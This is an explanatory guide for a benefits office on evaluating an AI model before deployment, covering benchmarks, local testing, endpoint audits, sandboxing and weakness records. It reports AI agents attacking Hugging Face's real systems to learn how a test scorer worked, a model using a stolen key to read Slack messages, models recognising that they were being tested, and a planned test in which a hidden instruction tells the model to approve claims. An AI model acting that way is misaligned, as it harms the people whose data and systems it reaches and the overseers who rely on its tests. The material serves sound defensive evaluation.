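These percentages don't predict how the model will perform for the office, because OpenAI ran many of the tests without the product's safeguards and often chose tasks likely to provoke failures. Its test for factual errors uses conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI says real error rates should be much lower.

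A buyer also can't tell from a relative figure such as "ten times as often" whether Astra failed once in 20 tasks or once in 2,000, so the office has to look for the underlying rates in the accompanying chart. The launch announcement lists 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The test apparently concerns misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities, but a buyer might take the figure for the rate at which Astra invents facts.

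The card also includes outside evaluators' findings and their reservations about them. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and found little of it. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the extra-high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

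### When two results disagree

The office will often find two different scores for what looks like the same test. Reuel and colleagues found gaps of more than 5% in 51.9% of the cases where several organisations reported the same measurement. Before deciding that one of the scores is wrong, the office should check four things in order.

1. Did both testers use the same version of the model? In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Their scores on biology questions could differ for that reason alone.
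2. Did they use the same task set? Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives Astra 87.3%, while its score on version 4.0 is about 58%. The harness also differed.
3. Did they use the same scoring rule?
4. Did they allow the same budget, through the same harness? On a test of financial modelling, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% through OpenAI's Codex software and 7.9% through ChatGPT.

If all four match and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the reports really do conflict. The office should write to both evaluators and base its plans on the lower score until one of them finds the cause.

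#### OSWorld 2.0

OpenAI advertises a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8's score is 20.6%, so Astra looks more than three times as good. The first check doesn't apply because these are different models, but the other three all show differences.

| | Claude Opus 4.8: 20.6% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | All 108 tasks, June 2026 | Only the tasks that work offline, from the August 2026 release |
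| Scoring rule | Full completion | Partial credit |
| Budget | 500 steps at the maximum reasoning setting | Best score at any reasoning setting; no step limit given |

The scoring rule matters most. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the model receives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each task. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same 82 offline tasks, defines the two rules for *N* tasks as:

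partial credit = 100 × (sum of all *s*) ÷ *N*

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) ÷ *N*

A model that scores 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on five tasks would get 74% under the first rule and 20% under the second. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two advertised figures. The remaining 18 come from some mixture of better performance, different tasks and a different budget.

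OpenAI's announcement contains a much fairer comparison. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same offline tasks with partial credit. Astra's 2.4-point lead on 82 tasks could easily be due to chance.

The benefits office needs every part of a letter to be correct. If a letter has the right name, amount and reason but the wrong appeal deadline, it would get three marks out of four under partial-credit scoring, and the claimant could still lose the right to appeal. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a full-completion score for Astra, so the office can't tell from it how often the model finishes a whole job correctly.

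Evaluations that use the same scoring rule can still differ in smaller ways. *RSIAgent* counted one task as zero because the task's setup had failed, which can lower a score by up to 1.2 points. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands, whereas most official baselines work only through the screen. It also used one model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. Model judgements make up only about 12% of the total score on OSWorld 2.0, but a model that grades its own work may be lenient.

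#### Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Snorkel AI reports 58.2%, with a margin of 2.8 points for variation between runs. Both used the same model, benchmark version and pass-or-fail rule, but Snorkel AI used Codex at the maximum setting, while OpenAI reports the best score at any setting. The 0.3-point gap is well within the margin, so it doesn't need an explanation. A score of 60% from a third evaluator would also be within the margin.

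### When a second report isn't independent confirmation

Agreement between two reports is reassuring only if each evaluator ran the tests separately. OpenAI and Snorkel AI give the same Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%), Claude Fable 5 (44.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (19.1%). Separate runs would rarely match to the decimal for all three models, so at least some of the figures probably come from the same runs. Snorkel AI's percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, for a total of 330. If that is how it tested them, the two Astra scores differ by only one success, 191 versus 192. Until someone confirms that the runs were separate, a buyer should count the two reports as one piece of evidence.

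Even separate runs are subject to the same errors if they use the same tasks or harness. A wrong answer key will mislead both evaluators, and a harness that loses part of a document will lower both scores. Suppose a second evaluator runs the office's 250 tasks through the vendor's script and the model gets 219 right. This makes a counting mistake in the first report unlikely. But the office can't add the two results and claim 439 out of 500, because there are still only 250 tasks.

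A test would be much better confirmation if its evaluator collected its own documents, wrote its own script and had people check its answer key. Even if it gave 81% instead of 88%, the office would learn more from it than from another 88% on the same tasks.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI traces the incident to difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. An ExploitGym score is the share of problems a model solves, so it doesn't show whether the model attacked anything else while solving them.

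OpenAI has published three figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits target in the test it built afterwards: 48% in the launch announcement, 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% in the card's appendix. Part of the difference comes from the appendix using a slightly updated test. The rest may come from OpenAI sometimes describing the measure as a "substantial" attack and sometimes as any attempt. The differences hardly matter to a buyer of Astra, because Astra's rate was zero each time.

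But zero on one test doesn't settle the question, as OpenAI acknowledges. AISI put Astra in a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a hard hacking task. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

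Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary work. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious oversteps, about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

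Newer models don't always do better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The worst behaviour came up in hacking tests, and OpenAI believes, from its own later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so the office shouldn't conclude that a model drafting letters will start hacking. But a model can do a task well without staying within its permissions, and the 88% is evidence only of how well it does the task. A model that can't find a payslip in one claimant's file might look in another's. AISI's result suggests that a clear written prohibition would make this much rarer but might not stop it completely. The office should repeat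 any test of this behaviour when it moves to a new version of the model.

### The office's list of suspected weaknesses

OSWorld 2.0 offers more clues, although it doesn't cover Astra. In one of its tasks, a reimbursement claim, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, notice a new email that changes the case, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Across the benchmark, agents were good at individual steps but failed because of mistakes any caseworker will recognise: they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check.

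The office can now write its list. The last column is meant to keep colleagues from treating a weak suspicion as an established fact as they share the list.

| Suspected weakness | Evidence | How well the evidence fits the office |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a document and writes a confident, wrong letter | 16 of the 30 failures in the evaluator's test | Well: same version, similar documents |
| Guesses when a document is missing or the search fails | OpenAI's test with the search tool unavailable; OSWorld 2.0 | Fairly well, if the office uses its search tool |
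| Overlooks a rule, or a document that arrived later | OSWorld 2.0 | Loosely: other models and much longer jobs |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document | Gray Swan's attacks | Fairly well: claimants supply the files, though most will never try this |
| Opens or discloses another claimant's records | OpenAI's workplace tests; the 2026 incidents | Only if the model can reach more than one file |
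| Adopts the claimant's view of the case without saying so | OpenAI's tests with health questions | Loosely: a different subject |
| Refuses a sensitive case, or leaves out part of the evidence | 4 refusals in the evaluator's test | Well for refusals; nobody has checked for omissions |

The first two weaknesses deserve the most test cases, because a letter based on a misreading or a guess can look exactly like a correct one. The office can skip the fifth if caseworkers attach the documents themselves and the model has no access to anything else. It can also skip the card's findings about hacking and biology, since it won't use the model for either.

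## Running a small test before use

The benefits office's list of suspected weaknesses comes mostly from tests that other people ran on other kinds of work. The office can test the model on its own claim files to see how often those weaknesses occur there, and whether the model does as well on decision letters as the 88% suggests.

Hospitals faced a similar question with the Epic Sepsis Model, an older kind of model that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplied it with its medical-records software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient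 with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Another hospital might have got a better or worse result, and would have had to check its own records to find out.

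### Drawing cases from real work

The office should use closed claims, because it already knows how they ended. It should pick them at random from the past year, since staff who choose "typical" files tend to leave out the messy ones. A caseworker then rechecks each decision, because some old letters contain mistakes and some rules have changed.

Claim files contain personal data, so the office has to find out whether the vendor may keep what it receives or train on it. Replacing names and numbers with invented ones is better than blacking them out, because blacked-out documents would look different from the ones the model will process in use. The office also needs about 20 extra files for adjusting its instructions, so that it doesn't adjust them using the same files it later uses to score the model.

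A random sample may contain few examples of a suspected weakness, so the office adds some deliberately. It counts these separately, because otherwise the overall score would depend on how many hard cases it chose to add. The random files already test for misread documents. For the other weaknesses, the office can alter closed files or pick suitable ones:

| Suspected weakness | Test cases | What counts as a failure |
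|---|---|---|
| Guesses when a document is missing | 30 files without the decisive payslip | The draft states an income instead of asking for the payslip |
| Overlooks a later document | 10 files with a corrected payslip added | The draft uses the old amount |
| Obeys a hidden instruction | 10 files with a line in a scanned document telling the model to approve the claim | The draft follows the line |
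| Adopts the claimant's view | 10 files, each run with and without a letter arguing the claimant's case | The finding changes although the evidence is the same |
| Refuses, or leaves out evidence | 10 files that mention violence or serious illness | The model refuses, or the draft omits a relevant fact |

### Choosing the number of cases

The number depends on how small a difference the office wants to detect. Suppose it would want to know if the model's accuracy on its own work were 78% instead of 88%. The usual formula is:

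*n* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁))²

*p*₀ is the reported accuracy and *p*₁ is the lower one. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which would raise a false alarm one time in 20 if accuracy hadn't changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For 88% and 78%, the result is ((0.637 + 0.348) ÷ 0.10)², or just over 97, so 98 cases are enough. Detecting a fall to 83% would take about 364 cases, and a fall to 68% about 27.

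The formula treats the 88% as exact, although it comes from only 250 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two tests, allowing for the uncertainty in both, the office would need about 200 cases. It settles for 100 because caseworkers have to grade every case.

### Fixing the pass mark beforehand

People who see a disappointing score are tempted to decide it was good enough all along. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means agreeing on the aims and methods before collecting any data. The office needs only one page, which should state the number of cases, what makes a letter correct, and what the office will do at each score.

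Suppose the office wants at least 80% of drafts to be correct, because caseworkers would save too little time otherwise. With 100 cases, the 95% interval lies entirely above 80% if 88 or more letters are correct, and entirely below it if 72 or fewer are. The office can therefore plan for three results:

- 88 or more: the model passes.
- 73 to 87: the test hasn't settled the question, and the office looks for the cause of the failures before deciding.
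- 72 or fewer: the model fails in this configuration.

Some errors also matter more than others. The Network's guide gives the example of a hiring tool, where a business may care more about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through. A benefits office will probably worry more about a wrong denial than a clumsy sentence, so it might decide to investigate after even one wrong appeal deadline. A 1% limit on such errors wouldn't be useful, because 100 letters are too few to confirm that the rate is that low.

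### Running the test and grading the letters

The test should use the exact configuration that the benefits office plans to use: the medium reasoning setting, the office's own instructions, the search tool, the product's safeguards and the account it will pay for. If a caseworker pastes documents into a chat window instead, the office learns little about the search tool.

Someone should first run about five of the spare files and read all the output, to catch broken formatting or a token limit that cuts letters short. The Network recommends alternating between small and larger runs until the test works, and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, someone may later mistake an early failure for part of the result.

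Caseworkers can grade all 100 letters against a checklist: correct facts, correct rule, correct deadline and no unsupported statements. Two of them should grade the same 20 letters separately. If they often disagree, the checklist is too vague and needs rewriting before anyone relies on the score. The office can also mix in 20 letters that its own staff wrote, without telling the graders which ones they are. Graders are then less likely to treat the machine's letters more harshly or leniently than the staff's, and the office gets a human score for comparison. If a later test is too large for people to grade, a language model can do most of the grading, but people still need to check a sample.

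The office should also run 20 of the files five times each to see whether the model reaches the same decision every time.

### What the office finds

Suppose 78 of the 100 letters are correct, which gives an interval of about 69% to 85%. This result falls in the office's middle range, so the test hasn't shown whether the model meets the 80% standard. Of the 20 staff letters, 18 are correct, but their interval of 70% to 97% is too wide to show that staff do better.

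The model did 10 points worse in the office's test than in the report, with an interval of about 1 to 19. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or nearly twice as large. The two tests also covered different jobs, so the office can't conclude that the evaluator got its score wrong.

The failures are more informative than the totals, so caseworkers sort the 22 incorrect letters by their main error and compare them with the evaluator's 30 failures.

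| What went wrong | Office's 100 letters | Evaluator's 250 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a document | 7 (7%) | 16 (6%) |
| The search tool missed the right document, and the model guessed | 8 (8%) | Not tested |
| The letter had the right facts but the wrong rule or deadline | 4 (4%) | Not tested |
| The model refused or left out evidence | 2 (2%) | 4 refusals (2%) |
| The output was cut short | 1 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
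| The scorer rejected a correct answer | None found | 7 (3%) |

The model misread documents about as often as the report suggested. More than half of the failures the office found came from searching and applying rules, which the evaluator didn't test.

The added cases show a more serious weakness. In 9 of the 30 files without the decisive payslip, the model made up an income instead of asking for the document. The interval for that rate is about 17% to 48%, and even 17% would be a problem. The model ignored the hidden instruction in all 10 files, but 10 is too few to be very reassuring, since a model that obeyed one such instruction in four would still have about a 6% chance of ignoring all 10.

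### Finding the cause of the gap

Sorting the failures suggests causes, but a caseworker can misjudge why a letter went wrong. The office can check a suspected cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Test more files | The gap shrinks |
| Stricter grading | Have caseworkers grade answers that the evaluator accepted | They reject many of them |
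| The office's configuration | Change one setting or tool and rerun every file | The score rises |
| Harder documents | Ask the evaluator's kind of question about the office's own documents | The model does worse than on the evaluator's documents |
| A harder job | Compare those answers with the letters on the same files | The answers are right but the letters are wrong |
| An inflated score in the report | Rerun the evaluator's tasks, then try new ones like them | The score isn't reproducible, or it falls on the new tasks |
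| A different or faulty model behind the service | Check the endpoint, as described below | Answers differ from earlier ones under the same settings |

The search tool seems the most likely cause of the failures. To test this, the office attaches the right documents to each request and reruns all 100 files, including those that succeeded the first time. If it reran only the 22 failures, some would pass by luck, and the office would miss any earlier successes that now failed.

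Suppose 85 letters are now correct, with 9 that had failed now passing and 2 that had passed now failing. The paired interval for the improvement is about 1 to 13 points, so the search tool probably accounts for a good part of the gap. The remaining 3-point difference from the report could easily be due to chance. The office used these 100 files to improve its configuration, so it needs fresh files for a final score.

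Rerunning the evaluator's own tasks can separate the effect of the configuration from that of the files. The office's evaluator keeps its 250 tasks private, but suppose it agrees to publish 50 of them with its results, which counted 44 as correct. The office runs the same 50 at its medium reasoning setting with its own instructions, and the model gets 43 right. The model succeeded on 3 tasks only in the evaluator's run and on 2 only in the office's, so the evaluator's score is higher by 1 task, or 2 points, with an interval of about −7 to +11.

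The lower reasoning setting and the new instructions therefore don't seem to harm reading much, though 50 tasks can't rule out a moderate loss. If the office had got only 35 right, it would have had good reason to suspect its settings or the service before its files. If a report uses a public benchmark, users can run this kind of test without the evaluator's help. But the newer model they test may have seen the tasks in training, which makes a matching score less reassuring.

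### Checking which model the service provides

An endpoint is the address where the office's software sends requests. The office can't see which model answers them, and asking the model doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a model's answers often identified its family or developer correctly but were unreliable about its size or whether the provider had compressed it. A hidden instruction could also make the answers name a different model.

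The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 that didn't disclose where they got their access, and audited three in depth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical test through the official service and about 37% through each of the three. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. The study excluded official cloud services and intermediaries that disclose their sources, so its results don't apply to them. The benefits office buys from the developer, so it has less reason to suspect a swap.

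Legitimate providers can still change how a model behaves, for instance by compressing its weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs only the text of the answers. The user collects several answers to each of about 20 prompts from the endpoint, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The distance between the two sets is:

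*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(trusted, endpoint)

*S* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions where both have the same character. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, answers from different sets will be about as similar as answers from the same set, and *D* will be close to zero. To see how large *D* could be by chance, the user shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates *D* each time.

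In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers didn't share the work before publication with any provider they tested. A difference doesn't prove that an endpoint is worse, since the distance between its outputs and those of the published weights was only moderately related to its accuracy on a programming test.

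Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick one item from a list. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can help identify a model. The auditor asks five questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. For each question, the auditor sums (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over all the choices, using the counts expected if both endpoints had the same pattern. A further formula combines the five results.

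In a cost study of four models, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus $0.06 to $0.96 to build the stored fingerprint. But it can raise an alarm when the model is the same and only the settings differ. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, while some other models often failed. A user who gets an alarm should therefore check the settings first.

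A dishonest provider can get past either kind of test by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the right model. It can also use a different model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues had a compressed model answer 20% of requests, a version of model equality testing did no better than chance at detecting it. Token probabilities, which some services return along with the text, are stronger evidence, but the user needs a copy of the model to compare them with, so this check doesn't work for closed models such as Astra.

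Special hardware can certify which software and weights are running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, it reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once. The provider has to install it, so a user can only ask for it in a contract.

### Detecting later changes

The same tests can show whether a service has changed since the office tested it. The office compares new answers with those it saved from the same endpoint on the day of its local test. This doesn't require a trusted copy, so it works for closed models too. The office can repeat the comparison each month, with the same instructions and settings, and rerun some of its claim files if the pattern of answers changes.

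Monthly checks can miss short or partial faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, and an unrelated change in how traffic was distributed raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the system drop the most likely next token.

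At a rate of 0.8%, the first bug would have affected about 2 of the 250 requests in an audit like Miao and colleagues', far too few to notice. It affected some users much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server. The problem was much rarer for customers who used the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led to the investigation, and privacy rules slowed it by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. It had fixed all three bugs by 18 September.

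An office without technical staff should give caseworkers an easy way to report strange drafts, with the date and time, and have somebody check the vendor's status page when several reports arrive together. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public notice about these bugs, announced the investigation before the company had found all the causes.

### Keeping agent tests away from live systems

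If the office later lets the model open files, update records or send letters by itself, it will have to test the model as an agent. A mistake in such a test can do real damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the test should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent from affecting anything outside it.

NIST (2026) gives an example in slides on its AI work. To test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. A benefits office could do the same on a much smaller scale:

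- Build a copy of the case system with invented claimants, and restore it to the same state before each run.
- Give the agent passwords that work only in the copy.
- Block all network traffic except requests to the model, and check the block by trying to get past it.
- Send outgoing letters to a folder that only the testers can open.
- Store the log where the agent can't change it.

The office should also add records that no task requires, such as a neighbour's claim with a similar name. If the agent opens one, the testers will see this in the log, even if the final letter is perfect. They should count it as a failure and find out whether the agent opened the record by mistake or went looking for it.

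### What each level of preparation allows

| Who is available | Test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A manager and a caseworker | 20 files, run by hand and graded by the caseworker | Common failures. A fault that affects one file in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once |
| Someone who can write a simple script | 100 or more files, the added cases, repeated runs and a saved fingerprint | A fall of about 10 points, inconsistent decisions and later changes in the service |
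| Engineers | A logged agent test in a sandbox | What the agent opened, changed or tried to do on the way to its result |

Testing 20 files is much better than testing none, but a fault that affects one file in a hundred has only an 18% chance of appearing among them. An office that can test only 20 should focus more on what went wrong than on the score.

Engineers can use an existing framework instead of writing all the test software themselves. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send requests to the model, handle errors and keep logs, and both include many public benchmarks. The Network recommends such frameworks because custom code is more likely to contain mistakes and is harder for others to rerun.

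Staff time usually costs far more than the model. If grading a letter takes 15 minutes, 100 letters take 25 hours. If each file contains 20,000 tokens and the model produces 3,000 more, including its reasoning, the whole run would cost about $7 at the September 2026 prices that Miao and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

### Shared guides and services

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The Network refers evaluators to it for advice on matching measures to an organisation's aims, starting with a small trial, and choosing between automatic graders. The kit covers finished applications, so it suits a deployer like the benefits office better than a guide to testing models would, though someone at the office still has to choose the files and grade the letters.

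According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) in July 2026 to test models on data that their developers can't see. Organisations can contribute their own data and tasks, and NIST will run leading models on them and report how the models compare. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and takes only a few outside tasks in its first phase.

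NIST plans to add language tasks later. A group of benefits offices could then offer a shared set of anonymised claim files, which would spread the work of preparing them. Each office would still need a small test of its own configuration. PYMNTS also reports that NIST warned that early results may not predict performance in other uses and that publishing them doesn't amount to government approval.

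Federal agencies can expect more direct help. NIST describes an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI through USAi. USAi is GSA's platform for trying out and adopting AI models. A city office can't rely on this help for its own purchase, but it can ask GSA whether any results for the same model are public.

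## Recording weaknesses and setting conditions of use

The benefits office now knows a good deal about how the model fails, but the findings are spread across the evaluator's letters, OpenAI's system card and a folder of graded drafts. A weakness record puts them in one list, with the evidence, consequences, precautions and an owner for each weakness. The office needs this record to decide whether and how staff may use the model. A manager and a caseworker can write it without technical help, unless a precaution involves software.

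### What an entry contains

The *weakness* should be something a caseworker could recognise in a letter, such as "invents an income when the payslip is missing". "May hallucinate" is less useful because it applies to every language model and gives no indication of what to do about it.

The *evidence* has to include the configuration used to produce it. The office used its search tool for the first run of 100 letters but attached the documents for the second, so a failure rate from one run may not apply to the other.

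The entry for *How often it happens* should be a count with an interval, such as "9 of 30 files, 17% to 48%". If nobody has measured the frequency, the entry should be "unknown" rather than a word like "occasionally", which readers will interpret according to what they already expect.

*Who is harmed* also covers how serious the harm is and whether the office can put it right. For example, someone who is overpaid may be told months later that they have to repay the money.

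The *precaution* names a step and the person who takes it. "Staff should be careful" doesn't count.

The *remaining risk* is what is left once the precaution is working. It needs its own estimate because precautions fail too.

The person listed by name under *Who accepted it* should be a manager with the power to stop using the model. The vendor and the IT department shouldn't accept a risk that falls on claimants. If no manager will sign, the remaining risk is probably too high.

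The *retest trigger* is the event that makes the entry out of date.

### Found, suspected and untestable weaknesses

Each entry also needs a status, because the office has to respond differently to a weakness it has seen than to one it has only read about. A weakness is *found* if it occurred in the office's own test, and the office then needs a precaution that deals with it. A weakness is *suspected* if the evidence comes from other people's tests and the office hasn't run its own. The office can then run a test, or choose a precaution that works however common the problem is. Some weaknesses *could not be tested*, so the office needs a way to notice them in use and limit the damage.

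Without these labels, people can mistake a suspected weakness for "no known problem" once the person who recorded it leaves. Weaknesses that can't be tested are even easier to lose track of, because there is no test result to record.

An entry should also stay when a test finds nothing. The model ignored the hidden instructions every time, so that entry should read "not seen in 10 files; the rate could be as high as 28%", where 28% is the top of the Wilson interval.

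### How well human reviewers catch errors

Having a caseworker read the letter before it goes out is the obvious precaution against almost every weakness. Some of the best evidence on whether this works comes from medicine, because many clinicians now edit drafts written by software.

*For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, though about an eighth of the problem remained. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. But few chose to use the drafts, and the time savings were inconsistent, which should worry an office buying a model to save time.

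Other research, however, finds that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. According to earlier work summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't point out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. People also skip their own checks more often under a heavy mental load, according to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A caseworker with 40 letters to clear before lunch is under that kind of load.

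*For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. The benefits office's worst weakness is hard to spot for this reason. A letter that states an invented income looks complete, and a caseworker will catch the error only by looking for the payslip and finding none.

The way the office organises the review can affect how much caseworkers rely on the AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely on an AI less if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. A caseworker could write down the decision, the amount and the appeal deadline before opening the draft. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A page reference next to each amount is therefore likely to help the caseworker more than a persuasive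 paragraph about why the decision is right.

None of this research involved benefit letters, and clinicians have an advantage over caseworkers because they attended the consultation. The office can test its own reviewers by planting errors in letters. It should tell staff beforehand and make sure no altered letter is sent. Suppose it plants 30 errors and caseworkers catch 21, or 70%, with an interval of 52% to 83%. They catch 14 of the 15 wrong amounts and deadlines but only 7 of the 15 omissions. Review would then guard reasonably well against misread documents but poorly against missing evidence.

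The office should repeat this check after a few months, since habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old practice.

### Three entries for the benefits office

| | Found | Suspected | Could not be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Invents an income when the decisive payslip is missing | Opens or discloses another claimant's records | Writes faulty letters during a brief fault in the provider's service |
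| Evidence and configuration | The office's test, at medium reasoning with the search tool | OpenAI's workplace tests and AISI's simulation, in other configurations; the office has no engineers to build a sandbox | Anthropic's bugs in 2025, in another company's service; the office can't cause such a fault in advance |
| How often | 9 of 30 files (17% to 48%) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who is harmed | Claimants who lose money they are owed, or have to repay money later | People whose income or address reaches a stranger | Anyone whose letter the model drafts during the fault |
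| Precaution | A caseworker ticks off the required documents before the model receives the file | The search tool stays off, and the model has no access to the case system | Caseworkers report odd drafts to the office manager, who stops use after two reports in a day |
| Remaining risk | The caseworker ticks a document that isn't there | The caseworker attaches the wrong person's document | The fault is too subtle for anyone to notice |
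| Accepted by | Head of benefits | Head of benefits, advised by the data protection officer | Head of benefits |
| Test again | With a new model version or new instructions | Before anyone turns the search tool on | After the provider announces a fault |

The precaution in the first entry doesn't depend on the model, or a reviewer afterwards, detecting that documents are missing. The office can also instruct the model to request missing documents, but it would have to test whether the model does.

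The document check needs its own test. Suppose caseworkers notice the missing payslip in 29 of the 30 altered files. If the model invents an income in 30% of the files they miss, it will invent one in about 1% of all files without a payslip (1/30 × 9/30). The samples are so small that the true figure could be several times higher. The 30% also comes from the configuration with the search tool, so the office should measure it again with attached documents.

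### From the record to a decision

Each entry leads to one of three decisions:

- *Use* the model if the risk would be acceptable without any precaution.
- *Use it with conditions* if the office has a precaution and some evidence that it works.
- *Wait* if the harm could be serious and nobody has shown that a precaution works.

A decision to wait can apply to a single feature. Under the second entry, the office has to wait to use the search tool but can still use the model with attached documents.

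The office also needs to measure final accuracy on fresh files. Suppose it grades 100 letters and finds 86 correct, with an interval of 78% to 91%. The office had decided in advance to treat such a result as unsettled. But the 80% standard was only about saving caseworkers' time, while the danger to claimants depends on how many errors the reviewer misses.

About 14% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss about 30% of errors, so about 4% of letters would go out wrong (0.14 × 0.30), or about 420 a year if 10,000 are sent. Uncertainty about the reviewers' miss rate alone gives a range of about 230 to 670. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, half of which were omissions.

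These numbers look bad until one compares them with the staff's own letters, of which 2 in 20 were wrong. With so few staff letters, the office can't tell whether the model with a reviewer does better or worse than staff working alone. That is enough to justify a trial with conditions but not a full changeover:

- The trial lasts three months and covers one type of claim.
- A caseworker attaches the documents and ticks them off before the model drafts anything.
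- The caseworker writes down the decision and the deadline before reading the draft.
- A second caseworker checks every denial.
- The model has no access to the case system and can't send letters.

If the office can't spare the staff for these steps, it should wait. The precautions were the reason for accepting the risks, so an office that drops one during a busy week is running a risk that nobody has accepted.

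### What existing rules let a user ask for

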